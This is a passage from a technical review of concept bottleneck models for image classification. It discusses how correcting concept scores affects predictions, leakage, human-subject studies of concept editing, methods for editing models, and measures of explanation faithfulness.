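Choosing the lower-harm model of the two also meant fixing fewer wrong diagnoses. When the researchers corrected two features per case, the difference was 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points of all cases.

The clinical evidence has serious limits. The 21 comparisons share images and models, so they amount to one study. On BUS-BRA, the models predicted each of the six features less accurately than always giving the most common answer would. Worst-case training was clearly worse on balance only where the models predicted the features poorly. On images where they got nearly 90% of the features right, the difference was too uncertain to show whether it was better or worse. The result can also depend on the shared starting point. With one type of label predictor on BUS-BRA, the worst-case model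 did better from its own starting predictions once both responses were rescaled to equal harm.

The only independent test used 146 reserved cases and also equalised harm by rescaling. The loss after correction was 0.0083 higher with worst-case training, but the 95% interval ran from −0.0014 to 0.0206, so the test was inconclusive. These results don't settle which kind of training would serve radiologists better, but they are a strong reason not to judge training by harm alone.

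### Corrections on damaged or unfamiliar images

Corrections should be most valuable when the image is poor, for example when an x-ray is noisy but an expert can still read it. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) shows that models with leakage often benefit much less from corrections in such cases. In a concept embedding model (CEM), the vector that a correction selects still comes from the noisy image, so even after a user corrects every concept, the label predictor receives vectors unlike those it learned from. The researchers call this leakage poisoning. It differs from intervention harm in that accuracy may still rise, but by less than it should.

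A CBM with one number per concept doesn't have this problem. Once the user has replaced every score, the prediction no longer depends on the image, so accuracy is the same for noisy and clean images. But if the concept set is incomplete, accuracy is low for both.

The researchers' own model, MixCEM, tries to keep useful leakage and drop the rest. Each concept has a fixed "present" vector and a fixed "absent" vector, which are the same for every image, plus a residual vector r(x) for each that depends on the image. The vector for "present" is

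c⁺ = c̄⁺ + (1 − H(p)) r⁺(x),

where c̄⁺ is the fixed part, p is the predicted probability of the concept and H(p) is its entropy, which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when p is 50%. Noise makes concept predictions less certain, so the image-dependent part fades. Training also drops residuals at random and adds a class loss that uses only the fixed vectors and the true concepts.

The researchers scattered black and white dots over test images. On a version of AwA2 with few concepts, MixCEM's accuracy after corrections was up to about 48% better than the CEM's. They also compared each model with a classifier that received only the corrected concepts, because a model that also has the image should do at least as well. MixCEM usually met this standard, except on CIFAR-10 and for a short stretch on CelebA, while the other models with leakage often didn't.

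MixCEM only partly solves this problem. On CUB with a reduced concept set, both MixCEM and the CEM reach about 74% accuracy on clean images. With noise on 5% of the pixels and no corrections, MixCEM's accuracy falls to 29.7% and the CEM's to 24.1%. When concepts are missing, corrections don't always restore MixCEM's accuracy to its level on clean images. If the noise also hides a concept from the expert, the expert can't correct it. MixCEM also relies on uncertainty to detect when the residual may be misleading, so the residual could still affect the prediction for an unfamiliar image that the model scores confidently.

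### What accuracy after correction says about faithfulness

If a model's accuracy rises as its concept scores are corrected, papers often treat this as evidence that the model uses its concepts properly. For example, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rises steadily as more groups of concepts are set to their true values, and concludes that its models "truly leverage accurate concept information".

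Such a curve shows that the class prediction responds to the values a user enters. If accuracy stays flat while a user corrects many wrong scores, the model probably relies on something else. But the curve can't show that the model's own scores are true of the image, because each correction replaces one of them. In a CBM with one number per concept, accuracy after full correction tests only the label predictor. On the noisy images, for example, it reaches the same level however badly the concept predictor has failed. On CUB, the entered values also reveal the species.

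Training can produce a rising curve even when it doesn't push the scores to match concept labels. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network, assigned a concept to each of 22 neurons, and trained it with the endpoint loss but no loss for predicting concepts. Its accuracy rose when he set those neurons to the true concept values. The neurons came to reflect the concepts to some extent, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.81, well below the 0.94 of his models trained on concept labels. MixCEM also responded well to corrections when Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues switched off its concept loss.

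A model can respond well to corrections even when its prediction depends on more than the displayed scores. The model with 500 unnamed activations responded very well, even though much of its accuracy came from those activations.

*Concept Labels Are Not Enough (2025)* found that in models where less information seems to bypass the concepts, entering true values helps predictions more and deliberately entering false values hurts them more. The paper describes this as responsiveness rather than as a direct measure of leakage. That caution is justified, because scaling up a model's response to corrections could also increase both effects without reducing the information that bypasses the concepts.

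## What happens when people make the corrections?

In most experiments on correcting concept scores, a program looks up the true value in the dataset and enters it. A person has to notice that a score is wrong and then judge for herself whether, for example, a bird's beak is curved. She may have little time for each image. She also has to decide how far to trust the model's prediction, which she can ignore whether or not she has corrected any scores.

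In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) call it unrealistic to assume, as is usual, that people recognise when to step in and always enter the right value. Their model learns when to hand a concept over to a person. In a test on CUB, they simulated people who make mistakes, based on the uncertainty that CUB's annotators had recorded, and found no advantage in handing concepts to them. For one photograph of a sparrow, the model handed over five concepts, including the underparts, which were partly covered by grass, and the back, which was barely visible. The concepts that a model is unsure about may also be hard for people. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) relabelled CUB so that people could express how sure they were, and found that training on such labels may help models handle uncertain corrections.

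### Dermatologists and card players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave people a slider for each concept. Twelve dermatology specialists and trainees each looked at ten images and judged whether each showed melanoma or a harmless growth, with a CBM as a second opinion. The seven who moved any sliders were right 78.6% of the time, and the five who moved none were right 78.0% of the time. In a second study, 104 people played Blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Of the 52 who had sliders, 23 used them, and they did not play significantly better than the others.

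Many of the edits were not corrections. Furby and colleagues counted an edit as a correction if the participant moved a slider once, to nearly 0 or nearly 1. By this rule, the specialists made 48 corrections and 45 other edits, and the card players made 83 corrections and 160 other edits. Participants often seem to have moved a slider just to see what the model would do, and simulated corrections don't include edits of this kind.

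The edits mostly made the concept values more accurate but rarely improved the accuracy of the model's predictions. Furby and colleagues suspect that people and the model rely on different concepts. The Blackjack players who edited also agreed with the model more often, and Furby and colleagues warn of over-trust. But agreement is a crude measure of trust, since two good players will often choose the same move independently. Each group also had only 13 players.

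### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran two much larger studies, with 705 participants in total. Each participant sorted ten items into two classes without feedback. The model was right on eight of the ten items. The researchers assigned participants to one of four levels of support: no model, the model's predicted class, the predicted class plus six concepts, or the predicted class plus six concepts that participants could switch on and off. Switching a concept updated the predicted class.

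In the first study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, a familiar task but one with concepts that were open to interpretation, such as "operational tone". In the second, 342 people had to tell two species of sparrow apart. Few people know these birds, but concepts such as a striped chest were easier to see. Bogani and colleagues chose photographs that clearly showed every relevant part of the bird and checked the concept labels by hand, which avoids the usual problem with CUB's species-level labels.

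| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows | Sparrows that the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Predicted class | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Class and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Class and editable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% |

With emails, participants did better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, and the three kinds didn't differ significantly. But when the model was wrong, participants who saw fixed concepts were right on 68% of the emails, compared with 55% for those who saw only the predicted class.

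With sparrows, both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the group without support, while the group that saw only the predicted class did not. But neither concept group did significantly better than the class-only group, so these results don't show that the concepts made the difference. The benefit came from the birds that the model classified correctly. On the birds it got wrong, all three supported groups tended to do worse than the group without support, although none of these differences was significant.

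Participants were more likely to change wrong concepts than correct ones. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones; with emails, they changed 22% and 9%. About a third of the people who could edit never did, so those who edited sparrow concepts must have changed roughly half of the wrong ones. These rates may be higher than in ordinary use, because the instructions asked people to adjust the concepts to match their own assessment even if they agreed with the predicted class.

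It is harder to say whether editing improved the answers, because participants chose when to edit. With sparrows, they were right 88% of the time when they edited and 79% when they didn't. The analysis allowed for differences between people and between photographs, but people may also edit when they are paying more attention. With emails, participants were right 82% of the time when they edited and 83% when they didn't. One likely reason is that the email concepts were vaguer. When two of the researchers labelled them independently, they agreed 74% of the time, compared with 90% for the sparrow concepts.

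The strongest result in favour of editing excludes the 30 participants who never edited. Without them, accuracy in the editable sparrow group rises from 83% to 86%, which is significantly better than the class-only group (p = 0.049). But the comparison is no longer randomised, and people who choose to edit may be more careful anyway. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole result, because the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement with emails. Their tables do show a shift in the same direction, however. Compared with the class-only group, the odds of a right answer rose from 1.39 to 1.89 times as high with sparrows, and from 1.15 to 1.41 times as high with emails, even though email answers were no better when people edited. This pattern could arise because more careful people chose to edit, so the sparrow result is suggestive at best.

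Editing had little effect on confidence and trust. In the sparrow study, people with editable concepts were more confident than people without support (median 4 against 3 on a scale from 0 to 6). Confidence didn't differ between the groups in the email study. Overall trust in the model didn't differ significantly between the supported groups in either study. When people who never edited were excluded, the editable groups gave lower ratings on one of eight questions, about whether the system could do the task better than a novice. They may have trusted the model less because they had looked closely at its mistakes, but this comparison has the same selection problem.

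An exploratory analysis of the sparrow study suggests that wrong concepts can also lead people to reject correct predictions. When participants saw fixed concepts, each additional concept error was associated with 0.72 times the odds of accepting a correct prediction. When participants could edit the concepts, errors made little difference. The two trends differed significantly (p = 0.042), but neither was significant alone.

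In the sparrow study, Bogani and colleagues excluded 38% of the people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks. About two thirds of those failures were in the group without support. They then placed the last 151 recruits in whichever groups were short of people instead of assigning them at random. The results were the same for the first 400 people alone, but the exclusions were uneven across groups there too. If the people left in the unsupported group were unusually attentive, the study understates the benefit of support.

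Both Bogani and colleagues and Furby and colleagues measured decisions, confidence or trust, but neither tested whether the explanation was faithful in any of the four senses. The sparrow study shows why good decisions don't establish faithfulness. The concept predictor had learned CUB's labels for the colours of the crown and the nape, but participants saw these concepts labelled "crested head" and "warm-colored eyebrow". Someone who switched on "crested head" was actually switching on the label predictor's input for a brown crown. The edit could still improve the prediction, because the study treats both features as signs of the same species.

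### Robots and simulated experts

*Measuring What Matters* uses no human participants, but with its synthetic images, researchers can vary who makes the corrections and which concepts are available. The task is to sort fictional robots into two types by their body parts. An ordinary network without concepts reaches 88% accuracy.

The corrections come from three sources: one that always enters the true value, a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time on every concept, and a language model given the picture. The benchmark allows corrections only on robots whose predicted type seems likely enough to change. Each cell below gives accuracy after correcting up to one concept, up to three, and all of them. The first two rows are for an ordinary CBM and the other three for a label-free CBM.

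| Concept set | No corrections | True values | Simulated expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts from the true rule | 84.5% | 91.8 / 91.8 / 92.0% | 88.6 / 86.6 / 86.0% | 83.9 / 83.5 / 83.6% |
| Concepts that annotators would list | 77.6% | 83.5 / 84.5 / 85.7% | 81.8 / 81.8 / 80.5% | 80.5 / 80.7 / 80.3% |
| The annotators' list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 60.8 / 57.3 / 53.6% | 57.6 / 53.2 / 52.3% | 59.1 / 56.2 / 53.3% |
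| Concepts written by a language model | 72.7% | 66.6 / 64.3 / 64.1% | 61.9 / 58.2 / 55.4% | 52.8 / 44.6 / 41.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 71.1 / 68.6 / 68.4% | 68.3 / 65.5 / 58.7% | 64.8 / 53.9 / 49.9% |

In the first row, the simulated expert helps most when allowed only one correction. Each further answer can replace a correct score with a wrong one, and if the errors are independent, the expert gets all seven concepts right only about 21% of the time. Accurate corrections can also make a prediction worse, but here the expert's mistakes are enough to explain the decline.

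The language model is also right about 80% of the time, yet its corrections slightly lower accuracy in the first row. Its mistakes are concentrated on whether the robot has knees, the concept that most often needs correcting, where it does no better than guessing. When the researchers swapped only the two sources' answers about knees, accuracy with one correction allowed rose from 83.9% to 88.5% for the language model and fell from 88.6% to 84.0% for the expert. A corrector's average accuracy therefore matters less than its accuracy on the concepts that the bottleneck model gets wrong.

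Even perfect corrections leave the second row below the ordinary network, because one important concept is missing. A robot's type depends partly on whether its feet are pointy or flat. The annotators' list instead has six specific foot shapes. These are the only foot shapes in the training images, but 40% of the test robots have other shapes. For these robots, the correct value of every foot concept is "no", so no correction can indicate whether the feet are pointy. With every concept corrected, the CBM classifies 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest.

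In the last three rows, even true values lower accuracy. To find out why, the researchers replaced each concept's score with a value matching the model's own yes-or-no answer. Accuracy fell by exactly as much as it did with the true values for the last two concept sets, and by 11.3 points instead of 14.7 for the set labelled by CLIP. Most of the loss therefore comes from overwriting the exact score, whether the new value means yes or no. The researchers attribute this loss to leakage. The replacement values, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the training scores, may also contribute because they are unusually extreme.

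Correcting every concept also lowered a label-free CBM's accuracy on photographs of 25 CUB species, from 84.8% to 44.5%, while the accuracy of a CBM trained on human labels rose from 39.6% to 70.6%. These figures come from a single training run.

A second benchmark accounts for the corrector's time. Models check whether Sudoku boards are valid and pass the uncertain ones to a person, who can verify single rows, columns or blocks instead of the whole board. Allowing up to three checks per uncertain board raised the share of work that an ordinary CBM saved from 79.8% to 81.9%. Unlimited checks let the CBM decide more boards, but the share fell to 74.5% because the checks took effort. The estimates vary a lot between training runs, so the fall is uncertain.

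A model can also keep its accuracy but lose most of the benefit of corrections. In the robot task, knees count slightly against one of the two types, so their true weight is negative. A developer might reasonably forbid a negative weight, since both types can have knees and the concept predictor can't detect them in the small images. Training then sets the weight to zero. Accuracy on the training data drops only from 93.0% to 91.5%, and accuracy on new images rises because the model no longer uses a knee score that is pure guesswork.

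But if a concept's weight is zero, correcting its value won't change the prediction, even when the person correcting it can see the knees clearly. Correcting every concept adds only one or two points of accuracy with the restriction, compared with about eight without it, and the restricted model ends up less accurate than the unrestricted one. The penalties that many CBMs use to keep explanations short could have the same effect, because they can also remove the weight of a concept that the model detects badly but a person would easily recognise.

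## Can scores be corrected for all images at once?

Overwriting a wrong score corrects one photograph but doesn't repair the concept predictor. To correct the scores of all images, someone has to change the model itself, which has three parts that can be edited:

- the concept predictor, which computes the scores from the image;
- the concept set, which can gain or lose concepts;
- the class weights, which set how much each score counts towards each class.

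Only changing the concept predictor changes how the model scores concepts. In the toy example, a plainly curved beak gets a score of 0.2, and species B beats species A by 2.2 to 0.7. Raising A's weight for the beak from 2 to 10 gives A 2.3 points, so the prediction changes to A. But the model still gives the curved beak a score of 0.2, and the new weight affects every other bird.

### Teaching the concept predictor with a few labels

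Selvaraj and colleagues, who found that CLIP's scores often disagree with experts' labels, also proposed a remedy called contrastive semi-supervised learning, or CSS. It leaves CLIP unchanged and adds a linear layer W that corrects CLIP's scores:

ĉ = CLIP similarities + W × (average features of the image's patches).

Only some of the training images need concept labels. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

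1. The concept loss compares the scores with the concept labels, after a softmax has put both on the same scale. It is zero for images without labels.
2. The contrastive loss extends what the model learns from the labelled images to the rest. Each training batch contains pairs of images, and each pair comes from a different class. For a pair with scores ĉᵢ and ĉⱼ, the loss is −log[exp(cos(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ)/τ) / Σₘ exp(cos(ĉᵢ, ĉₘ)/τ)], where m runs over all the other images in the batch and τ sets how sharply the loss separates them. It is low when images of the same class have similar scores and images of different classes don't.
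3. The class loss is the usual one for predicting the class from the scores.

| Dataset | Labelled images per class | Concept accuracy, CLIP | Concept accuracy, CSS | Class accuracy, CLIP | Class accuracy, CSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 9 (30% of the labels) | 24.4% | 63.5% | 75.8% | 81.5% |
| RIVAL | 8 (0.1%) | 58.9% | 77.5% | 95.6% | 98.5% |
| AwA2 | 10 (1.4%) | 49.0% | 81.1% | 90.1% | 93.2% |

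Concept accuracy rose by 29.95 points on average. Using half of the available labels, the method also raised accuracy on 31 features of white blood cells from 42.6% to 64.2%, close to the 66.1% of an ordinary network trained to predict those features.

These before-and-after figures concern only whether the scores are true of the image, not the other three kinds of faithfulness.

The gains need some caution even as evidence that the scores are true of the image. On CUB, 63.5% is still well below the roughly 90% that always answering "no" would probably reach, so it may reflect the cut-off more than the scores. On AwA2, a chimpanzee's eight highest scores after training included "fast" and "smelly". A photograph can't show a smell, so the model must have learned what is true of chimpanzees in general.

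The contrastive loss encourages this. It treats a male and a female of one species as a matching pair and pushes their scores together, even if their colours differ. On CUB, the average spread of the scores within a species fell from 0.19 to 0.08. Selvaraj and colleagues count this as an improvement, but a model that described each photograph accurately would need some of that spread. The loss also pushes the scores of different species apart, which helps classification but could add leakage, because nothing requires the separation to come from the named concepts.

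Other methods need similarly few labels. In *Semi-Supervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) generate provisional concept labels for the unlabelled images. With real labels for 10% of the images, concept accuracy on four datasets averaged 2.44% below that of the best fully supervised model, and class accuracy averaged 3.93% below. *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) also uses provisional labels, derived from similarities. The concept predictor can learn the errors in provisional labels, as it does with CLIP's surrogate labels.

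*Concepts Worth Having* (2026) refines the scores of a vision-language model with labels for as few as 340 images. Its model, VH-CBM, predicted concepts more accurately than VLG-CBM on every dataset tested, by a small margin on CUB and by up to about 37 points elsewhere. With labels for 7% of the CUB images and a CLIP backbone, its concept F1 score came within about 3 points of a baseline trained on all the labels. More accurate concepts were not always better separated from each other. On CUB, VH-CBM separated concepts better than VLG-CBM with one backbone (0.71 against 0.61) but worse with CLIP (0.53).

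All of these methods teach the model which concepts are present but not where to look. Yan and colleagues add that information by marking regions in the training images.

### Editing without retraining

Adding or correcting labels normally requires retraining the model, which can take hours. In *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hu, Ren and colleagues (2024) estimate the result of retraining instead. They use influence functions, a statistical technique for working out how a fitted model would change if its data changed slightly.

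Let θ be the weights of the trained concept predictor and ∇L(x, c) the gradient of its loss for one image x and one concept label c. At the end of training, the gradients for all the labels add up to zero. Changing a label makes this sum nonzero. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Multiplying the new sum by the inverse of H estimates how far the weights have to move to bring the sum back to zero.

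| Edit | Estimated new weights |
|---|---|
| Correct some labels from c to c̃ | θ − H⁻¹ Σ [∇L(x, c̃) − ∇L(x, c)], summed over the corrected labels |
| Remove some images | θ + H⁻¹ Σ ∇L(x, c), summed over all labels of the removed images |
| Remove a concept | θ − H⁻¹ Σ ∇L(x, c), summed over all labels of the remaining concepts, which also determine H |

Suppose the backbone can't distinguish ten training photographs, and six of them are labeled "yes" for "white belly". With a loss of ½(score − label)², the concept predictor gives all ten a score of 0.6, and H is 10. If one of the four "no" labels should be "yes", correcting it changes its gradient from 0.6 to −0.4, a difference of −1. The new score is therefore 0.6 + 1/10 = 0.7, exactly what retraining would give. If the photograph is removed instead, the estimate is 0.6 + 0.6/10 = 0.66, while retraining on the other nine would give 6/9,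 or about 0.67.

Removing a concept is harder because the retrained predictor would have fewer outputs, and the formula doesn't work for models of different sizes. Hu and colleagues therefore hold the concept's final weights at zero during the edit and delete them afterwards. In a linear label predictor, an input of zero has the same effect as a missing one.

The label predictor also needs an update, because its inputs have changed. For corrected labels, its new weights are

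φ + H_φ⁻¹ Σ [∇L(old scores) − ∇L(new scores)],

where φ stands for its old weights, H_φ is the matrix of second derivatives of its own loss, and the sum covers all training images.

In a deep network, H may not have a usable inverse. Hu and colleagues replace H with an approximation called EK-FAC and add a small constant to keep the calculation stable. The table compares the edited and retrained models by F1 score and time in minutes.

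| Edit | Knee x-rays, retrained | Knee x-rays, edited | CUB, retrained | CUB, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change concept labels | 0.883 (298) | 0.881 (2.4) | 0.797 (86) | 0.796 (0.7) |
| Remove concepts | 0.845 (259) | 0.840 (2.4) | 0.781 (87) | 0.779 (0.6) |
| Remove 3% of the images | 0.881 (319) | 0.880 (2.5) | 0.784 (86) | 0.783 (0.7) |

Editing took about 1% of the time that retraining did, according to the paper's timings, though its text says 22–30%. The edited and retrained models have almost the same F1 scores, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. In the test of concept labels, Hu and colleagues changed one label in each of 3% of the images, which is about one label in 3,700 on CUB, with its 112 concepts. The comparison doesn't include the unedited model, which might have been just as close to the retrained one.

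A separate test gives better evidence that the edits have an effect. Hu and colleagues removed 200 training images and used a privacy attack that estimates whether a model was trained on a given image. The average attack score for the removed images fell from 0.064 to 0.052, close to the 0.049 for images not used in training.

Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models*, extend the method to new images, using the estimate θ − H⁻¹ Σ ∇L(x, c), summed over the labels of the added images. They also measured accuracy before and after an edit. A model trained on CUB with 10% of the class labels deliberately corrupted was about 77.3% accurate, and editing out the corrupted examples raised this to about 79.6%. When they instead flipped 10% of the concept labels, the edited model's F1 score came within 0.003 of the retrained model's.

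Each edit is an estimate, so errors could build up. Lin and colleagues therefore cleaned the data in ten rounds, each time editing the model from the previous round. When the class labels were corrupted, the final accuracy was within 0.2 points of a retrained model's. When they removed concepts, there was a steady gap between the edited and retrained models.

In these tests, Lin and colleagues knew which labels were wrong because they had corrupted them themselves. In practice, someone has to find the errors. Hu and colleagues suggest using the test images whose scores users keep having to correct. Adding these images to the training data with the corrected labels would make the corrections last.

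In both papers, an edit succeeds if the edited model matches a retrained one, but the retrained model may not be faithful. A model retrained on CUB's species-level labels can still infer a bird's belly from its head, and a perfect edit would reproduce this error in under a minute. Neither paper reports any of the four kinds of faithfulness before and after an edit. Editing is faster than retraining, but whether it makes the scores more faithful depends on the labels.

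### Changing the class weights

Some of the earliest lasting edits changed only the class weights, not the scores. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested such edits on post-hoc CBMs trained on biased photographs. In one case, every training photograph of a table also showed a dog, so the model learned to count "dog" as evidence for "table". The test photographs of tables had no dogs.

Pruning sets that weight to zero. Since this lowers the scores for "table" relative to the other classes, a second version also enlarges the class's remaining positive weights:

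new wᵢ = wᵢ × (1 + sum of the pruned weights / sum of the remaining positive weights).

This rescaling can have side effects. In the toy example, pruning the beak from species A leaves red wing as A's only positive weight, and rescaling raises that weight from 1 to 3. The red wing used to add the same amount to both species' scores, but now it adds more to A's.

Across ten biased datasets, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 68.6% with pruning alone and to 75.0% with pruning and rescaling. Fine-tuning on images like the test images gave 85.9%, so pruning and rescaling achieved almost half of that gain without new data. The hybrid model, which also has a direct path from the backbone to the class, improved less, from 65.7% to 71.3%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that the direct path still carried information about the pruned concept.

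In these experiments they knew which concept to prune. They also asked 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers, who didn't know what was wrong with the training data, to edit models for nine biased datasets. Participants saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to prune. On average, they pruned 3.65 concepts per model and took 34 seconds.

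| Edit | Accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Random pruning of as many concepts | 60.4% |
| Pruning by participants | 71.9% |
| Best choice at each step, using test data | 74.0% |
| Fine-tuning on images like the test images | 82.4% |

Each of the 30 participants improved accuracy on average across the datasets, and eight improved it on every dataset. The random control shows that their choices mattered. This time the hybrid model's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 73.6%, almost as large a gain as the ordinary model's. The figures cover only the affected class, so they don't show how the edits affected the other classes.

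Oikarinen and colleagues edited the weights of their label-free CBM for ImageNet by hand. They looked for photographs in which the concept scores seemed right but the predicted class was wrong. For each one, they chose a concept that mattered for the true class, raised its weight for that class and lowered it by the same amount for the predicted class. For example, they used the concept "a green color" to change a prediction from "cricket" to "grasshopper".

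Five such edits changed ten weights, fixed 38 predictions and broke 17. Accuracy rose from 71.98% to 72.02% overall, and by 4.2 points on the 500 validation images of the ten classes involved. The researchers seem to have used validation images both to help select the edits and to measure the gain, so the gain on new images may be smaller.

Both papers measured class accuracy before and after the edits, and neither edit could make a score more accurate or better grounded. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge this, saying they see no easy way to repair the part of the network that produces a wrong concept score. They recommend correcting the score for the individual image instead. In their example, the model mistook a strainer for a bonnet because "a hat" had a score of 2.70, and setting that score to 0 fixed the prediction.

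Changing the weights can still make an explanation more sensible, because "dog" no longer appears among the reasons for "table". For a post-hoc CBM, though, the change gives no information about the underlying network, whose original classifier may still use the dog.

### Adding and removing concepts

Sometimes no weights would help because the concepts don't distinguish the classes. After training with CSS, the model of Selvaraj and colleagues still confused California gulls with western gulls and common terns with Arctic terns. The two species in each pair had nearly identical concept scores and average concept labels. Selvaraj and colleagues then added 32 concepts for each of the four species, chosen from a list written by a language model. Errors on 30 California gulls fell from 27 to 14, and overall class accuracy rose from 81.45% to 82.57%. They didn't report whether the scores for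 the new concepts were accurate for the images, and extra scores can raise accuracy even when they are meaningless.

A concept can be removed by setting its weight to zero for every class, which seems simpler than correcting its scores. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) describes two ways this can fail. Other concepts may carry the same information, so a model that loses "beach" can use "harbor" or "lake" instead. The model may also have relied on the removed concept so heavily that it never learned to use better ones.

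In CBDebug, a person first marks the concepts that shouldn't matter, such as backgrounds in a task about birds. The method then retrains the model in three steps.

1. Label. The model's own scores for the unwanted concepts serve as labels for each training image. Nobody has to annotate the backgrounds.
2. Reweight. The method makes a copy of the data in which it shuffles the classes, so that the backgrounds no longer predict them. A classifier learns to tell the shuffled data from the original. If it gives a combination of class and background a probability η of coming from the shuffled data, images with that combination get a weight of η/(1 − η).
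3. Augment. Images with low weights are the ones that fit the bias, and the method alters many of them by blending in a picture of an unwanted concept. The class label stays the same.

Suppose 45 of 50 waterbirds and 5 of 50 landbirds are in front of water. Shuffling the class labels would put about 25 birds in each combination of class and background. A waterbird in front of water gets a weight of 25/45, or about 0.56, and a waterbird on land gets 25/5 = 5. With these weights, each combination counts as 25 birds, and the background doesn't help predict the class.

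Six computer science students marked the unwanted concepts for two kinds of model, a post-hoc CBM with a CLIP backbone and PIP-Net, whose concepts are typical image patches without names. The Waterbirds dataset has birds on misleading backgrounds, and the MetaShift task is to tell cats from dogs indoors and outdoors. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land, where a model that relies on the background does badly.

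| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Removal only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Reweighting without augmentation | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

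Removing concepts without retraining helped PIP-Net slightly but made the post-hoc CBM much worse. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the post-hoc CBM, which used only about 10 to 30 concepts, had ignored useful ones in favour of the background. Ordinary retraining brought the bias back. After users had removed background concepts such as "forest" and "tree", "bamboo" appeared among the five main concepts for landbirds.

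CBDebug beat the original model in all four cases, though augmentation didn't always add to the benefit of reweighting. Results for the post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Part of this variation may come from the users, since pairs who judged the same post-hoc CBM agreed on only about half of the concepts to remove.

The worst-group accuracy of post-hoc CBMs again improved when a language model, GPT-3.5, chose the concepts instead. On CelebA, where the task was to tell blond from dark hair, it rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. Some loss is understandable, because relying on a bias that holds for most test images raises average accuracy.

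Worst-group accuracy shows whether class predictions depend less on the background, but it doesn't measure any of the four kinds of faithfulness. In the post-hoc CBM, CBDebug retrains only the class weights, so every image gets the same concept scores as before. After retraining, the main concepts for waterbirds included "orange wings", "orange eyes" and "orange nape". These seem more relevant than "beach", but if the "orange wings" score responded to something other than wings before retraining, it still does.

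PIP-Net is different because CBDebug retrains the whole network, including the part that detects concepts. Enouen and Galhotra show the six most active concepts before and after retraining. Two of the original six were patches of bamboo, and parts of birds replaced them. This is some evidence that the concepts became better grounded, but Enouen and Galhotra didn't hide those parts of the birds to see whether the scores fell.

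## Do the concepts match what the underlying model has learned?

A post-hoc CBM keeps the original classifier's backbone but replaces the final layer that makes the decision. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) object in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* that the model being explained is then no longer the one in use. The concepts also often come from outside the network, from a language model or CLIP.

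The two models can also make different predictions for the same input. The post-hoc CBM that Yuksekgonul and colleagues built from 170 general concepts was 18 points less accurate on CIFAR-100 than the original classifier, so their predictions must have differed on at least 18% of the images. Even with equal accuracy, the models' predictions could differ, because they could be wrong about different images.

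### Information that a classifier has but doesn't use

In the earlier example, a network tells two species apart by wing colour alone, although its activations also reveal the beak's shape. Suppose a₁ is the activation for wing colour, a₂ is the one for the beak, and the original classifier's score for species A is 2a₁. If species A usually has a curved beak, a new label predictor will probably give the "curved beak" score some weight. The beak then affects the CBM's prediction, but the original classifier would give the same answer whatever the value of a₂.

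High concept accuracy shows only that a probe can read the concept information from the activations. To find out whether the classifier uses that information, researchers have to compare the concepts with the classifier's output, or change the activations and see whether the output changes.

### Rebuilding the classifier's output

Kumar and Ahuja take the first approach. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), tries to calculate a network's output from a concept explanation alone. It covers the final layer, where the score of class i is the product of a weight vector fᵢ and the activations h, leaving out the constant:

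yᵢ = fᵢ · h = ‖fᵢ‖ × (fᵢ/‖fᵢ‖ · h).

Written this way, the class's own weight vector is a single, nameless concept with importance ‖fᵢ‖. An explanation replaces it with several concepts, each with an importance αᵢₖ. The surrogate adds them up in the same way:

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ sᵢₖ(h),

where sᵢₖ(h) is the amount of concept k in the activations. The surrogate has no parameters to fit. Kumar and Ahuja keep it simple because it stands for the calculation that a reader has to do to get from the concepts to the prediction.

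The surrogate is evaluated by the average difference between yᵢ and ŷᵢ and by the error in its class probabilities, ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|, which ranges from 0 to 1. If the network gives species A 80% and B 20%, and the surrogate gives them 60% and 40%, the error in the probabilities is 0.2, even though both choose A.

To check SURF, they produced three explanations, ranging from perfect to meaningless, of a network trained on photographs of objects. They compared SURF with the tests that came with two earlier explanation methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP. "Same class" is the share of images for which the rebuilt output gives the same class as the network.

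| Explanation | Same class, ICE test | Same class, ConceptSHAP test | Same class, SURF | Probability error, SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own final weights | 100% | 9% | 100% | 0.000 |
| The same directions, random importances | 100% | 9% | 97.5% | 0.862 |
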